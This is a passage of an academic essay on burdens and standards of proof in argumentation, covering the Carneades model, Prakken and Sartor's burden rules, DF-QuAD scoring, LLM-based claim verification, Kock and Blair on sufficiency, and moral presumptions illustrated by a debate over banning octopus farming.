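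Gordon and colleagues discuss a case with this structure and defend the result. They see nothing odd in ignoring an argument that relies on the disputed premise, because somebody had the burden of proving that premise and didn't meet it. Other logicians, such as David Makinson and Karl Schlechta, think such an argument should still count against the conclusion, as a kind of "zombie" that is not quite dead. They seem to be right when the standard is beyond reasonable doubt, since an objection with an even chance of being correct is surely a reason to doubt. The user could solve the problem by applying only the scintilla standard to the disputed premise, but she would have to realise that this was necessary.

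### Reasons that add nothing

Selinger and Koszowy also object that reasons weaker than the strongest one have no effect, even if they are independent of it and of each other. If livelihoods and freedom are separate arguments against a ban, with weights of 0.35 and 0.3, the program compares 0.75 with 0.35, and the weight for freedom is not used. Adding ten more reasons with a weight of 0.3 would not change the result.

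One proposal is that two arguments on the same side should together weigh more than either alone, unless one already has the maximum weight, in which case the combination should too. If one argument gets stronger and the other stays the same, the combination should also get stronger. The formula *x* + *y* − *xy*, where *x* and *y* are the weights of the two arguments, has these properties. It gives the arguments from livelihoods and freedom a combined weight of 0.545, so the margin in favour of a ban shrinks to 0.205. The case for a ban still meets the preponderance standard but no longer meets the clear and convincing standard.

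Selinger and Koszowy suggest that a rule for independent arguments is useful even when the arguments overlap, because it sets an upper limit on their combined weight. On this view, the arguments about livelihoods and freedom together weigh between 0.35, if one adds nothing to the other, and 0.545, if they are independent. If a claim met its standard at both ends of this range, the evaluator could ignore the overlap. Here the result changes within the range, so she has to decide how much the two arguments overlap.

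The upper limit can be wrong, because reasons can also affect each other's strength. *Cumulative Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Informal Logic* (Walton and Gordon, 2017) discusses an example by Prakken in which heat and rain are each a reason not to go jogging. A particular jogger may find the two together pleasant, in which case the combination is a weaker reason not to go than either alone, or even a reason to go. Other reasons might reinforce each other. The separate weights alone are not enough to determine which will happen.

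Walton and Gordon partly accepted the objection, since they changed the program to handle reasons that accumulate. One of their examples is Sherlock Holmes's guess that Dr Watson has been in Afghanistan. Watson's tan suggests he has been in the tropics, which is weak evidence because he could have been in many other places. His military manner and injured arm suggest he has been in a recent campaign. The two lines of evidence together make Holmes's conclusion convincing, but a comparison of the strongest arguments would use only one of them.

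*Formalizing Balancing Arguments* (Gordon and Walton, 2016) describes the new version, in which each argument pattern has a weighing function. This rule calculates the argument's weight and can take into account which of its premises have succeeded. In the paper's example, a buyer is choosing between a Porsche and a Volvo. The function adds up points for the properties of each car that the evidence has established, such as its safety and speed, and gives more points to the properties that matter most to the buyer. A failed premise can weaken the argument without defeating it. It can even strengthen the argument, for instance if the
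 claim that a car is moderately safe fails because the car is very safe.

A weighing function improves on combining reasons by hand. In the 2009 model, an evaluator could merge the concerns about livelihoods and freedom into one argument with a weight of 0.5. But if the government then agreed to compensate farmers in full, the premise about livelihoods would fail and the whole argument would stop being applicable, even though the concern about freedom would remain. A weighing function could instead lower the argument's weight to 0.3.

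Whoever writes the function must still decide how far the reasons overlap. Gordon and Walton require only that an argument weigh 0 when an exception defeats it. They acknowledge that some functions may not be sensible, and leave further constraints to future work. An ethical theory might supply such constraints for weighing moral reasons. Yu, Cai and colleagues take a step in this direction in *Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* by formally modelling one theory of how reasons determine what is permissible.

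The 2016 version also addresses a related complaint from Selinger and Koszowy, who consider a family choosing between several holiday destinations, each with advantages and disadvantages. The earlier program evaluates each destination separately, so the result might be that the family should go to all of them. Gordon and Walton therefore let a single issue have several options, at most one of which can meet the standard.

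### Nobody to choose the standard

Selinger and Koszowy also think Carneades is too liberal in letting users change the standard of proof by clicking on a menu. They would prefer the description of an audience to include a rule that assigns a standard to each type of discussion. In court the law could supply this rule, but they doubt that standards from Anglo-American law are much help in judging what French people say about their cuisine. And if people disagree about which standard applies, they will need a standard for settling that disagreement.

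Gordon and colleagues could answer that they never intended the model to do this. They present it as a component of larger systems, whose rules would determine who may speak and which standard applies at each stage. This is reasonable where such rules exist. The argument about octopus farming has no such rules, so the program merely applies its default standard, preponderance.

The user could enter "a ban needs clear and convincing support" as a claim and add arguments for and against it. But the 2007 and 2009 models assign standards from outside the graph, so even if the claim were acceptable, the program would not change the standard for the ban. The user would have to change it herself, and would first have to choose a standard for the claim about standards.

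The same objection applies to α, β and γ, which have no agreed values. We can't use Kaplan's rule to set them, because it requires probabilities rather than weights, so no similar calculation shows that γ should be 0.3 rather than 0.4. If γ were 0.4, the case for banning octopus farming would be beyond reasonable doubt.

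## How do later models treat burdens and degrees of support?

Calegari and Sartor (2020), in *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation*, describe a murder trial in which a woman has shot a robber in her house. Nobody disputes that she killed him or that she meant to shoot. She claims he was threatening her with a gun, the prosecution claims he was running away, and the evidence conflicts. Under the usual rule, she has only the burden of production on self-defence, so she must offer some evidence for it. Once she does, the prosecution has the burden of persuasion and must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt.

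### Rewriting an argument in the middle of a trial

Carneades can represent each half of this rule, but not both at once. At the start of the trial, the user enters self-defence as an exception to the argument for convicting the woman, because an exception has no effect until somebody supports it. Suppose she then offers her evidence, but the trial ends with the matter in doubt, and neither "it was self-defence" nor "it was not self-defence" meets its standard of proof. The exception is then not acceptable, so it doesn't block the argument, and the program's result is a conviction.

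To get an acquittal, the user has to rewrite the argument once the woman has produced her evidence. He replaces the exception with an ordinary premise, "it was not self-defence", which the prosecution must then support. Gordon and Walton noticed in 2009 that users would need to do this. One could defend the change because the prosecution's task also changes when the accused raises self-defence.

However, in *On modelling burdens and standards of proof in structured argumentation* (2011), Prakken and Sartor pointed out that the rewritten argument creates a new problem. Suppose the prosecution proves that the only witness to the gun was somewhere else that night, instead of trying to show that the robber was running away. This defeats the case for self-defence, but nobody has given an argument for the premise "it was not self-defence", so the argument for conviction still fails. Prakken and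 Sartor think the prosecution should win if it defeats the defence's argument beyond reasonable doubt.

They also object that Carneades gives every statement its own standard of proof, whereas in law only the side with the burden has a standard to meet. If the claim of self-defence met its standard at the end of the trial, the woman would count, in Carneades, as having met a burden of persuasion that she never had.

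### What follows when a side fails to meet its burden

Prakken and Sartor's alternative depends on distinguishing default from inverted burdens of persuasion. A default burden applies to the main claim in a dispute and to whatever its supporters need to establish to prove it. If they fail to meet this burden, the claim is merely unproved, and a judge may stay undecided about whether it is true. An inverted burden arises when the law makes the opposing side prove part of its answer. If that side fails, the judge must accept the opposite of what it was trying to prove.

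Their example is a patient who sues a doctor after being injured in an operation for appendicitis. He argues that such operations are not risky, so the injury suggests negligence. The doctor replies that she has a good record. Suppose each argument has a weight of 0.5 and the standard is preponderance of the evidence. Italian law inverts the burden on negligence, so the doctor has to prove that she was not negligent, and a tie isn't enough. The judge must therefore accept that she was negligent, and the patient gets compensation. If the patient had the burden instead, negligence would be unproved and he would get nothing.

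An inverted burden also extends to the claims used to meet it. If the doctor argues that this operation was risky because tests showed that the patient had bad circulation, and the patient produces other tests that showed nothing wrong, the doctor must also prove the bad circulation. Prakken and Sartor work this out for the example but leave a general rule to later research.

Their claim that criminal law never inverts the burden of persuasion is too sweeping, since many American states require defendants to prove insanity. But it fits the murder trial, where the prosecution has a default burden on the absence of self-defence.

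### Self-defence with numbers

In Prakken and Sartor's model, two opposing arguments can defeat each other. An argument from the side with a default burden wins outright only if it outweighs the opposing argument by more than a set margin. If it is at least as heavy, but not by more than that margin, the two arguments defeat each other. If it is lighter, it loses outright. With an inverted burden, an argument that doesn't outweigh the opposing one by more than the margin loses outright.

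An argument is "justified" if it survives all the attacks on it, directly or because other arguments defend it. It is "overruled" if a justified argument defeats it, and "defensible" otherwise. A side meets its burden of persuasion only with a justified argument. For proof beyond reasonable doubt, Prakken and Sartor require a weight above 0.9 and set the margin at 0.8.

| Weight against self-defence | Weight for self-defence | Status of the two claims | Verdict |
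|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | "Not self-defence" is justified | Guilty |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Both are defensible | Not guilty |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | "Self-defence" is justified | Not guilty |

With weights of 0.95 for the prosecution's argument and 0.05 for the opposing one, the prosecution's lead is 0.9, which exceeds the margin. With 0.7 and 0.3, its lead is only 0.4, so the two arguments defeat each other. Prakken and Sartor write that in this case the conclusions, including the one that the accused deserves punishment, are "justified". This must be a slip, because their analysis of the example makes these conclusions only defensible when the prosecution's argument is stronger but not beyond reasonable doubt. With 0.4 and 0.6, the prosecution's argument weighs less and loses.

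The last two rows both end in an acquittal, but the court has good reason to believe the woman only when the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. A Scottish jury could once have marked this difference with a verdict of "not proven". Prakken and Sartor warn against reading much into the numbers, which they use as shorthand for judgments such as "much stronger".

The category of defensible arguments also preserves doubts that were lost in Carneades. The objection to banning octopus farming had no effect in Carneades when the evidence on one of its premises was tied, but it would remain defensible in Prakken and Sartor's model. If its weight of 0.35 is at least the limit for a serious objection, the case for a ban is not beyond reasonable doubt.

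### Doubt about an earlier step

Prakken and Sartor wanted their model to fit an approach that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. Dung represents a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments defeat which, and offers several criteria for choosing the ones that survive. *Relating Carneades with abstract argumentation via the ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (van Gijzel and Prakken, 2012) reports that the creators of Carneades had claimed it could not be expressed in this form, and proves that it can. The paper's translation accepts exactly the claims that Carneades accepts, gives the same result under all of Dung's criteria, and can be extended to circular graphs. It also reproduces the scintilla standard's fault of accepting both a claim and its negation.

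Prakken and Sartor compare the weights of two arguments about the same claim. Calegari and Sartor add that a side hasn't met its burden if an earlier step in its argument remains in doubt. For example, a witness's testimony might clearly rule out self-defence if true, but the prosecution has not met its burden if the witness's reliability is still in doubt.

Their model first marks each argument as accepted, rejected or undecided without regard to who has the burden, then uses the burden to settle the undecided ones. In the woman's trial, every argument about the gun and self-defence is undecided after the first stage. The second stage rejects the prosecution's argument against self-defence and accepts hers, so she is acquitted.

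In a version of the malpractice case, the doctor says that she followed the medical guidelines, and the evidence on this is tied. She has the burden of proving that she wasn't negligent, so the model's result is that she was. Calegari and Sartor then allow the judge either to remain undecided about whether she followed the guidelines or to accept that she did not. The first option seems to describe the judge's knowledge better. The second makes the judgment more coherent because it gives a reason for finding her negligent, but that reason comes from the burden of proof and not from evidence.

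Similarly, when the evidence is tied in the case of the woman who shot the robber, Prakken and Sartor would leave her claim of self-defence open, while Calegari and Sartor accept it. Both models acquit her, but an evaluator using the later one could not tell a well-supported claim from one that opponents had failed to disprove. The later model also leaves out differing standards of proof, which Calegari and Sartor describe as a possible extension.

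### The same standard for every option

Gordon and Walton didn't adopt default and inverted burdens when they revised Carneades in 2016. They were more interested in balancing, and thought Dung's approach unsuitable for it. A program that follows Dung works out which arguments survive before it determines which claims to accept. But when people weigh options, the weight of an argument can depend on which claims have already been accepted, as in the choice between the Porsche and the Volvo.

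The revised program therefore evaluates weights and claims together and applies a standard of proof to a whole issue. If the issue is what to do about octopus farming, the options might be a ban, regulation and no change. An argument against a ban becomes an argument for one of the other options, and every option must meet the same standard. Since only one option may succeed, the scintilla standard is no longer suitable.

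By default, an option succeeds if it has an argument that outweighs every argument for every other option. If the best arguments for a ban and for regulation both weigh 0.75, neither succeeds. A government still has to do something. A burden of persuasion would determine what happens in the meantime, but the model has no equivalent.

The revision doesn't solve the problem of self-defence either. If neither "it was self-defence" nor "it was not self-defence" meets the standard, both fail, and the verdict depends on whether the user entered self-defence as grounds for undercutting the argument for conviction or entered its absence as an essential premise. The program evaluates a graph in repeated steps, and Gordon and Walton conjecture, but do not prove, that starting with more claims already settled never undoes a result.

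### Scores from 0 to 1

Other researchers replace the choice between "accepted" and "not accepted" with a degree of support. The claim and each argument start with a value from 0 to 1. Arguments can support or attack the claim or each other, and a rule is used to calculate how far they raise or lower the claim's value. Antonio Rago and colleagues published one popular rule, DF-QuAD, in 2016.

DF-QuAD first combines the strengths of all the supporting arguments into one number, *S*, and does the same for the attacking arguments to get *A*. If the strengths on one side are *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the combined strength is

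1 − (1 − *v*₁) × (1 − *v*₂) × … × (1 − *v*ₙ)

A side with no arguments has a strength of 0. The rule then moves the claim's starting value, *b*, towards 1 or 0:

- If *S* is greater than *A*, the score is *b* + (1 − *b*) × (*S* − *A*).
- If *A* is greater than *S*, the score is *b* − *b* × (*A* − *S*).
- If they are equal, the score stays at *b*.

Suppose the claim that governments should ban octopus farming starts at 0.5, with a supporting argument of 0.75 and an attacking argument of 0.35. The claim's score is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.35), or 0.70. With no arguments, the score would be 0.5, because that was the chosen starting value. The 0.70 also depends on that choice, so it isn't a 70 per cent probability that a ban is right.

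Scores can represent partial doubt better than Carneades. Suppose somebody describes a farming method that avoids the distress, and an evaluator gives this objection a strength of 0.5 because she isn't sure the method works. The 2009 version of Carneades treats the objection as an exception, which either blocks the argument for a ban or has no effect. Under DF-QuAD, the objection attacks that argument and halves its strength to 0.375, and the score for a ban falls to about 0.51.

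Accepting or rejecting a claim by its score still requires a cut-off. If the starting value is 0.5, a cut-off of 0.5 is a preponderance standard, because the score exceeds it whenever the combined support is greater than the combined attack. A cut-off of 0.65 requires a lead of more than 0.3. But proof beyond reasonable doubt also limits how serious the opposing case may be, and no cut-off can do that, because support of 0.95 against an attack of 0.55 gives the same score of 0.70 as support of 0.4 with no attack.

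### Saying the same thing twice

Suppose the language model that wrote the argument for a ban adds a second paragraph that repeats the same reason in different words. If an evaluator counts this as a separate argument with a strength of 0.75, the combined support rises to 1 − 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.94, and the score rises from 0.70 to about 0.79. With a cut-off of 0.75, the repetition alone would get the ban accepted. The result in the 2009 version of Carneades does not change, because the strongest argument on each side still has the same weight, 0.75 and 0.35.

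The formula for two arguments, *x* + *y* − *xy*, is the one Selinger and Koszowy discussed for combining independent reasons. Someone therefore has to check that the arguments really are different before entering them, and a fluent writer can make that check difficult.

Repetition raises the score even more under some other rules. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) scores debates with a rule called quadratic energy, which adds up the strengths on each side. If the total support exceeds the total attack by *z*, the score is *b* + (1 − *b*) × *z*² / (1 + *z*²). The octopus claim scores only about 0.57 at first, but about 0.78 after the repetition. Before the repetition, an evaluator with a cut-off of 0.65 would accept the ban under DF-QuAD but reject it under quadratic energy, even though the arguments and their strengths are the same.

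### When a language model supplies the arguments

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find the arguments and choose their strengths. The system prompts the model for one argument supporting a claim and one attacking it, then for its confidence, from 0 to 100 per cent, that each argument makes a compelling case. DF-QuAD calculates the claim's score, and the system labels the claim true if the score is above 0.5. In a larger version, the model also writes a supporting and an attacking argument for each of the first two.

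This lets users see where a result came from and challenge it. In one example from Freedman and colleagues, the system wrongly classified a claim as false because the model had given a fallacious attacking argument a strength of 0.9. Reducing the strength to 0.5 changed the answer to true. They also prove that under DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument on the claim's side can never lower the claim's score.

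The starting value makes a large difference. For the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain, the supporting argument had a strength of 0.85, the attacking argument had a strength of 0.70, and the claim's final score was 0.75. The starting value must have been about 0.71, so the arguments raised the score by only about 0.04. In tests on 500 medical claims, GPT-4o was right 85 per cent of the time when asked directly. The simpler version of the argument system was right 83 per cent of the time when the model chose the starting value, but only 74 per cent when every claim started at 0.5. Much of the accuracy therefore seems to come from the model's initial opinion of the claim.

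Freedman and colleagues say that they neither validated nor tuned their cut-off of 0.5. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) uses the same cut-off, but its system accepts a claim that scores exactly 0.5, while Freedman and colleagues' system rejects it. The two systems therefore give opposite answers when a claim starts at 0.5 and the two sides are equally strong. In legal terms, Freedman and colleagues place the burden of persuasion on whoever makes the claim, and Han and colleagues place it on whoever denies it. Whether a system requires a score "above" 0.5 or "at least" 0.5 determines who loses a tie, though exact ties may be rare.

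Han and colleagues tested several systems on six collections of debates and discussions. The tasks included predicting whether a reply had changed somebody's mind and which side had won a US Supreme Court case. A recent language model was right 74.4 per cent of the time when asked directly, while Freedman and colleagues' method, using the same model, was right about 65 per cent of the time.

Han and colleagues' own method reached 78.4 per cent accuracy. It writes arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the debate and takes the starting value from a separate model built to choose between fixed answers. That model alone was right about 77 per cent of the time, so the arguments added little. Accuracy fell when Han and colleagues replaced the model's starting values with 0.5. These tests measure how well a system predicts a recorded outcome, and a debater can win without giving enough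 support for the conclusion.

Freedman and colleagues' system allows only one supporting and one attacking argument at each point, so the language model cannot enter the same reason twice there. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) removes this limit. Its system draws arguments about treatments for an aggressive brain tumour from clinical guidelines and scores them with DF-QuAD. It performed about as well as a language model that reasons before it answers, using a fraction of the computation. A doctor can correct an argument once and change the recommendation for every later patient to whom it applies. But if two guideline passages recommend a treatment for the same reason and the model turns each into an argument, that reason could count twice.

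Strengths can still be arbitrary when human reviewers are involved. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system in which an argument added by a reviewer gets a default strength of 0.85. The paper acknowledges that its checks of score stability do not show that the decisions are valid. If an evaluator used the 0.85 default with DF-QuAD and added one more objection to the ban on octopus farming, the ban's score would fall from 0.70 to about 0.42, however good the objection was.

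## Can a moral conclusion be held to a standard of proof, and which side must meet it?

In the overtime case, *E.M.D. Sales v. Carrera*, the Supreme Court decided how strongly an employer must prove that its representatives are outside salesmen. The justices applied no standard of proof to their own reading of the law. They considered the arguments and voted. American courts usually set standards of proof for facts, such as how a representative spends the day, but not for the rules they apply to those facts. The claim that governments should ban octopus farming looks more like a rule than a fact, so a standard of proof may not suit it.

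### An ugly but comfortable armchair

The Danish rhetoric scholar Christian Kock (2007), in *Norms of Legitimate Dissensus*, argues that sufficiency is the wrong test for any argument about what to do. In his example, Dick and Jane are thinking of buying a Chesterfield armchair. They agree that it is comfortable but ugly, yet Dick wants to buy it and Jane refuses. Neither has a fact wrong or dismisses the other's reason, but they rank comfort and elegance differently, and no measurement could show which of them is right. Kock calls this legitimate dissensus, meaning a disagreement that can outlast a reasonable discussion between reasonable people.

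Part of Kock's argument is that good reasons for action remain good reasons even when other reasons outweigh them. In *For Deliberative Disagreement*, a diner chooses lamb over cheaper chicken, but the lower price is still an advantage of the chicken. By contrast, if we infer from a young woman's nausea that she is pregnant, and she turns out to have gastritis, we were wrong about what the nausea showed. Kock accepts in *Deliberative Rhetoric* that scientists also have arguments of some weight for and against a theory such as the Big Bang. But the theory and its denial cannot both be true, whereas an armchair can be both comfortable and ugly.

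Kock also thinks that such reasons often have no common scale. He relies on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who calls two reasons incommensurate if neither defeats the other and they are not equally strong. It is then reasonable to act on either one. Kock concludes that premises about advantages can never be sufficient for a decision. His argument is that sufficient premises would leave the audience no choice, and practical arguments address people who are free to choose.

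Kock would judge a debater by how much she helps her audience decide. Jane shouldn't deny that the chair is comfortable, but should explain why its looks matter more to her, so that the couple's teenage children can make up their own minds. By this test, the language model's argument for banning octopus farming has a clear fault, since it doesn't mention the farmers. Kock could point this out without deciding whether the argument gives enough support for a ban.

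### Blair's reply

J. Anthony Blair, who introduced the sufficiency test with Ralph Johnson, answered Kock in *Rigour and Reason* (Windsor Studies in Argumentation, 2020). He thinks Kock takes "sufficient" in the mathematician's sense, in which a sufficient condition guarantees the result. Blair calls support sufficient when it makes it unreasonable to reject the conclusion or insist on more evidence, even though new information could still overturn the conclusion. Suppose the members of a hiring committee independently agree that one candidate is excellent and clearly better than the others, and that nothing counts against her. They have enough support to offer her the job, although their evidence doesn't guarantee that she will do it well.

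Kock also objects that sufficiency is all or nothing, while reasons have degrees of strength. Blair replies that sufficiency is vague and can have degrees too, as when someone's income is more or less enough for a mortgage. A standard of proof provides a neater answer, because it sets a cut-off on something that comes in degrees. In one of Kock's own examples, a traveller either has enough time to catch a plane or doesn't, even though time is a matter of degree.

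Cases with good reasons on both sides are harder. In 2013 Blair thought that two opposing arguments couldn't both be sufficient, because each would first have to refute the other. He now thinks he conceded too much. If the arguments for and against a policy are equally good, he says, there is a stalemate, and people who have to decide could toss a coin. But they may still have sufficient support for a more modest conclusion, such as that the money the policy would save is a good reason to adopt it.

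This is true, but two evaluators can agree that there is enough support for calling octopus suffering a good reason for a ban and still not know whether there should be one. Blair also agrees with Kock about the armchair. He thinks arguments cannot settle differences of taste, so no test of arguments applies to them.

Much therefore depends on how many moral disagreements resemble the one about the armchair. Kock's examples mostly concern advantages and drawbacks. In a footnote in *Deliberative Rhetoric*, he acknowledges that this simplification leaves out arguments from duty, such as the argument that a proposed war would violate international law. Dick and Jane have no such duty to consider when they disagree about the armchair, but the language model's moral premise, that nobody may impose severe suffering for a food people can do without, is a claim about duty. Someone who accepts it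 thinks the taste of octopus could never justify the suffering, however much people enjoyed it, so she doesn't treat the suffering as a drawback to weigh against the taste.

### Weighing what has no common scale

Carneades can represent Dick and Jane's disagreement by treating them as two audiences. If Dick weights comfort at 0.7 and ugliness at 0.4, and Jane reverses the numbers, the case for buying the chair meets the preponderance standard for Dick and fails it for Jane. Whether an argument gives enough support then depends on the audience, which Kock himself thinks is unavoidable when values are involved.

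A single person who cannot compare the two values is harder to represent. Suppose their daughter Chelsea can't say whether comfort or elegance matters more. If she thought they mattered equally, a small discount on the chair should persuade her to buy it. If the discount makes no difference, she wasn't weighing the reasons equally, but she wasn't giving either one more weight. Carneades cannot express this, because any two weights are either equal or unequal.

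A standard that requires a margin can partly make up for this. If Chelsea gives each side a weight of 0.5 and the standard requires a lead of more than 0.3, a discount that adds 0.05 to the case for the chair won't change the result. The program would still report that neither buying the chair nor leaving it in the shop has enough support, which is close to what she thinks. This is only a workaround, because the margin is meant to guard against mistakes, and a large enough discount would exceed it even if Chelsea still couldn't compare the reasons.

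### Proving what the law is

In a dispute over a prenuptial agreement, an American judge refused to hear two linguists testify about what the agreement meant, saying she didn't need a linguist to tell her what English meant. Gary Lawson's *Linguistics and Legal Epistemology* (1995) describes this as a symptom of a deeper mistake about law.

He imagines a contract that sets a price according to how the public understands a certain phrase. If the parties disagreed about this, a court should hear a linguist, because public understanding is a question of fact. If the same phrase appeared in a statute, a judge would almost certainly treat the same question as one of law and refuse to hear the linguist, even if the judge believed that a statute means what the public takes it to mean.

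Lawson argues that on almost any theory of interpretation, claims about the law are ultimately claims about facts. Depending on the theory, the relevant facts might be what the public understood, what lawmakers intended or whether an interpretation would promote a certain policy. We can ask anyone who makes a factual claim what they counted as evidence, how heavily they weighed it and how much of it they required. A judge's theory of interpretation helps to settle what counts as evidence and how heavily to weigh it, but courts rarely say how much they require.

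A few American jurisdictions are exceptions and require the government to prove its reading of a criminal law beyond reasonable doubt. Foreign law is another exception. Courts handle it much as they handle facts, with expert witnesses, a burden of proof and a standard, and Lawson says this has caused no serious trouble. He later expanded the argument into a book. According to BU Law's *Distinguished Legal Scholars Discuss Evidence of the Law*, the book adds two further conditions for proof: burdens of proof and principles of closure, which concern when people may stop looking for evidence.

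An unstated standard can affect the result of a case. Law & Liberty's *Gary Lawson on Proving the Law* discusses whether a court should strike down a statute if the challenger can show only a 51 per cent probability that the Constitution forbids it. Originalists, who interpret the Constitution by its original meaning, disagree. Schaerer proposes at least a preponderance of the evidence for claims about statutes, but clear and convincing evidence for claims about the Constitution, because a court's constitutional decisions are harder for voters to undo. This resembles Kaplan's reasoning, since a mistake usually does more harm if it is hard to reverse.

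How much of this applies to morality is less clear. Lawson considers a judge who thinks that a statute means whatever some moral theory says it should mean. Even then, he says, the content of the theory and whether an interpretation fits it are questions of fact. We could therefore ask for proof that utilitarianism, the theory that people should bring about the greatest total well-being, condemns octopus farming, but that proof wouldn't establish whether utilitarianism is correct. A lawyer can end the inquiry at what the legislature enacted or what the public understood, but ethics has no agreed authority of this kind.

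Lawson's three questions apply more widely than his claim about facts, because they make sense even if there are no moral facts. We can ask someone who favours a ban what she counts as a reason, how much weight she gives it and how much support she would need before accepting the conclusion. An evaluator who accepts the argument without answering the third question has still treated some amount of support as enough.

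### Meeting a standard and being true

Whether an argument meets a standard of proof is a different question from whether its conclusion is true. The case for banning octopus farming can meet the preponderance standard while failing the clear and convincing standard, but it can't be both true and false that governments should ban it. A new objection can also make a sufficient argument insufficient, though it would be odd to say that the objection had changed whether octopus farming is wrong.

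A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes. For a realist, a standard of proof works much as it does in court, and she can choose one by comparing how bad it would be to accept a false claim with how bad it would be to reject a true one. But she has no independent way to check the results. A DNA test can show that a court convicted the wrong person, whereas further moral argument seems to be the only way to discover that a moral conclusion was mistaken.

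Someone who denies that there are moral facts can't describe a mistake in this way, but she can still use a standard. She might ask whether the conclusion has enough support from values the audience already holds, or treat the standard as a rule for when a group may impose its view on people who disagree. She can consider how bad it would be to act on a judgment that people would give up after hearing more arguments, rather than compare true and false conclusions. A ban that ruined farmers would be hard to undo if people changed their minds, so she too has a reason to require a margin of support.

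An intermediate view between these two is that a moral claim is true if people would accept it after an ideal discussion. Meeting a standard of proof in that discussion might amount to being true, but a claim that met one in an actual discussion could still be false, because the participants may be badly informed or have missed an objection.

Kock supports his position with Aristotle's remark that "choice is not true or false". The remark is plausible about Dick's decision to buy the armchair. But "it is wrong to farm octopuses" is not a decision, and a moral realist can agree with Aristotle about choices while holding that this claim is true or false. Kock could reply that the claim is a proposal not to farm octopuses, but that reply needs a substantial theory of what moral language means, which his armchair example doesn't establish.

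A moral realist and someone who denies moral facts can agree that the language model's argument meets the preponderance standard if they weigh the reasons the same way. They may still disagree about why anyone should use that standard.

### Looking for a default

If neither side meets the standard, the side with the burden of persuasion loses. Dare and Kingsbury's *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* (2008) treats one-sided burdens as exceptional outside law and formal debate. But a government can't leave the question of octopus farming open as a seminar can, because it will either allow farmers to operate or not.

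Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Burden of Proof in Philosophy*, looks to law for rules for assigning the burden and concludes that rules based on the form of a claim, on degrees of belief or on consequences all fail to help. The octopus argument shows how hard such rules would be to apply. The burden might fall on whoever makes a positive claim, but both sides make one, since one says that governments should ban farming and the other says that people should be free to farm. It might fall on whoever holds the less widely believed view, but which view that is varies by country. Or it might fall on the side whose mistake would be worse, but to compare a mistaken ban with a mistaken permission, we already have to know how much octopus suffering matters.

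Moral philosophers more often appeal to a presumption about the subject itself. Three common ones favour liberty, existing practice and common moral belief.

### The presumption in favour of liberty

John Stuart Mill wrote in 1869 that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict or prohibit something. The best argument for this is that under the opposite rule, people would have to justify every action before doing it, and they could hardly do anything. A government can much more easily explain the few things it forbids, and it seems fair to ask it to, since it can enforce its rules with fines and prison.

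The presumption has been especially influential in bioethics. *Bioethical Burdens of Proof* discusses its role in the debate about selective reproduction, where the predominant view has become a liberal one that puts parents' freedom to select their children ahead of wider social concerns. Janet Radcliffe Richards makes a related argument about living people selling a kidney. She argues that a ban takes away an option that a poor seller may consider his best, and deprives a patient of a kidney. She concludes that opponents of organ markets have the burden of proof and have not met it.

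Koplin and Selgelid, in *Kidney Sales and the Burden of Proof*, raise four related objections to her method, which they think makes it harder to find out what there is most reason to do, all things considered. An organ market might pressure people in debt to sell a kidney and discourage others from donating one for free. Someone who started with those harms instead could say that the market's supporters have the burden of proof, so the burden would depend on which harm somebody happened to mention first.

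*Burden of proof in bioethics* describes a common strategy in which an author presents a prima facie case for a policy (one that holds at first sight), says that opponents have the burden of proof, and accepts the policy if they don't meet it. The article discusses organ sales, human enhancement and the precautionary principle, which in its usual form puts the burden on whoever wants to do something that might be dangerous. A new way of enhancing people can therefore start with a presumption in its favour, based on liberty, and one against it, based on precaution. The article concludes that the burden ultimately falls on policymakers, who should choose the policy with the best reasons behind it.

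The most serious objection to a presumption of liberty is that one person's freedom often affects somebody else. Kock discusses a Danish law that lets a couple with one foreign partner live in Denmark only if both are at least 24 and meet several other conditions. Opponents said the law restricted people's freedom to live with the spouse of their choice, while supporters said it protected young people's freedom by preventing forced marriages. Both sides could appeal to liberty, so a presumption in its favour would not settle which side has the burden of proof.

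People disagree about whether octopuses count as others whom farming could harm. If octopuses can suffer and their suffering matters, the farmer is the one interfering with others. Saying that he may continue until someone proves him wrong assumes that the octopuses have no equally good claim to be left alone. A defender of this presumption could limit it to actions that don't harm others. Few people would object, but the presumption would no longer settle who has the burden of proof in this dispute.

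### The presumption in favour of existing practice

The best argument for Whately's presumption in favour of existing institutions is that we know more about arrangements we have tried. People have also built their lives around them. For example, a fisherman who took out a loan to build an octopus farm while it was legal has a complaint against a sudden ban that someone who only hoped to build a farm lacks.

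One objection to a presumption in favour of existing practices is that many of them exist only through historical accident, or because they suit powerful people. People may also prefer what they are used to (status quo bias). The presumption has been controversial in the debate about world poverty. *Global justice and the logic of the burden of proof* (Räikkä, 2005) examines how defenders of conservative positions use the burden of proof when they deny that we have obligations to reduce poverty abroad.

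Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to check whether status quo bias is at work. They imagine a safe and affordable method of increasing human intelligence by genetic engineering. The test has four steps:

1. Identify the quantity that the proposal would change, in this case average intelligence.
2. Ask whether increasing it would be bad overall.
3. If the answer is yes, ask whether reducing it would be bad overall too.
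4. If the answer is yes again, ask for an explanation of why the present level is better than levels on either side of it.

Most opponents of enhancing intelligence wouldn't want people to become less intelligent either, so they are committed to saying that present intelligence is a local optimum, which means that a small move in either direction would make things worse. According to Bostrom and Ord, if a quantity can have many values and only a few are local optima, it is implausible that the present value just happens to be one of them. The burden of proof therefore shifts to those who think it is. If they can't explain why, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

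Alignment Forum's *reversal test* applies the same reasoning to lifespan. Someone who thinks longer lives would be bad should either want shorter ones or have strong reasons to think the present length is best. EA Forum's *The reversal test* adds that the test can be used outside ethics, on any decision about moving away from the status quo along a continuous scale.

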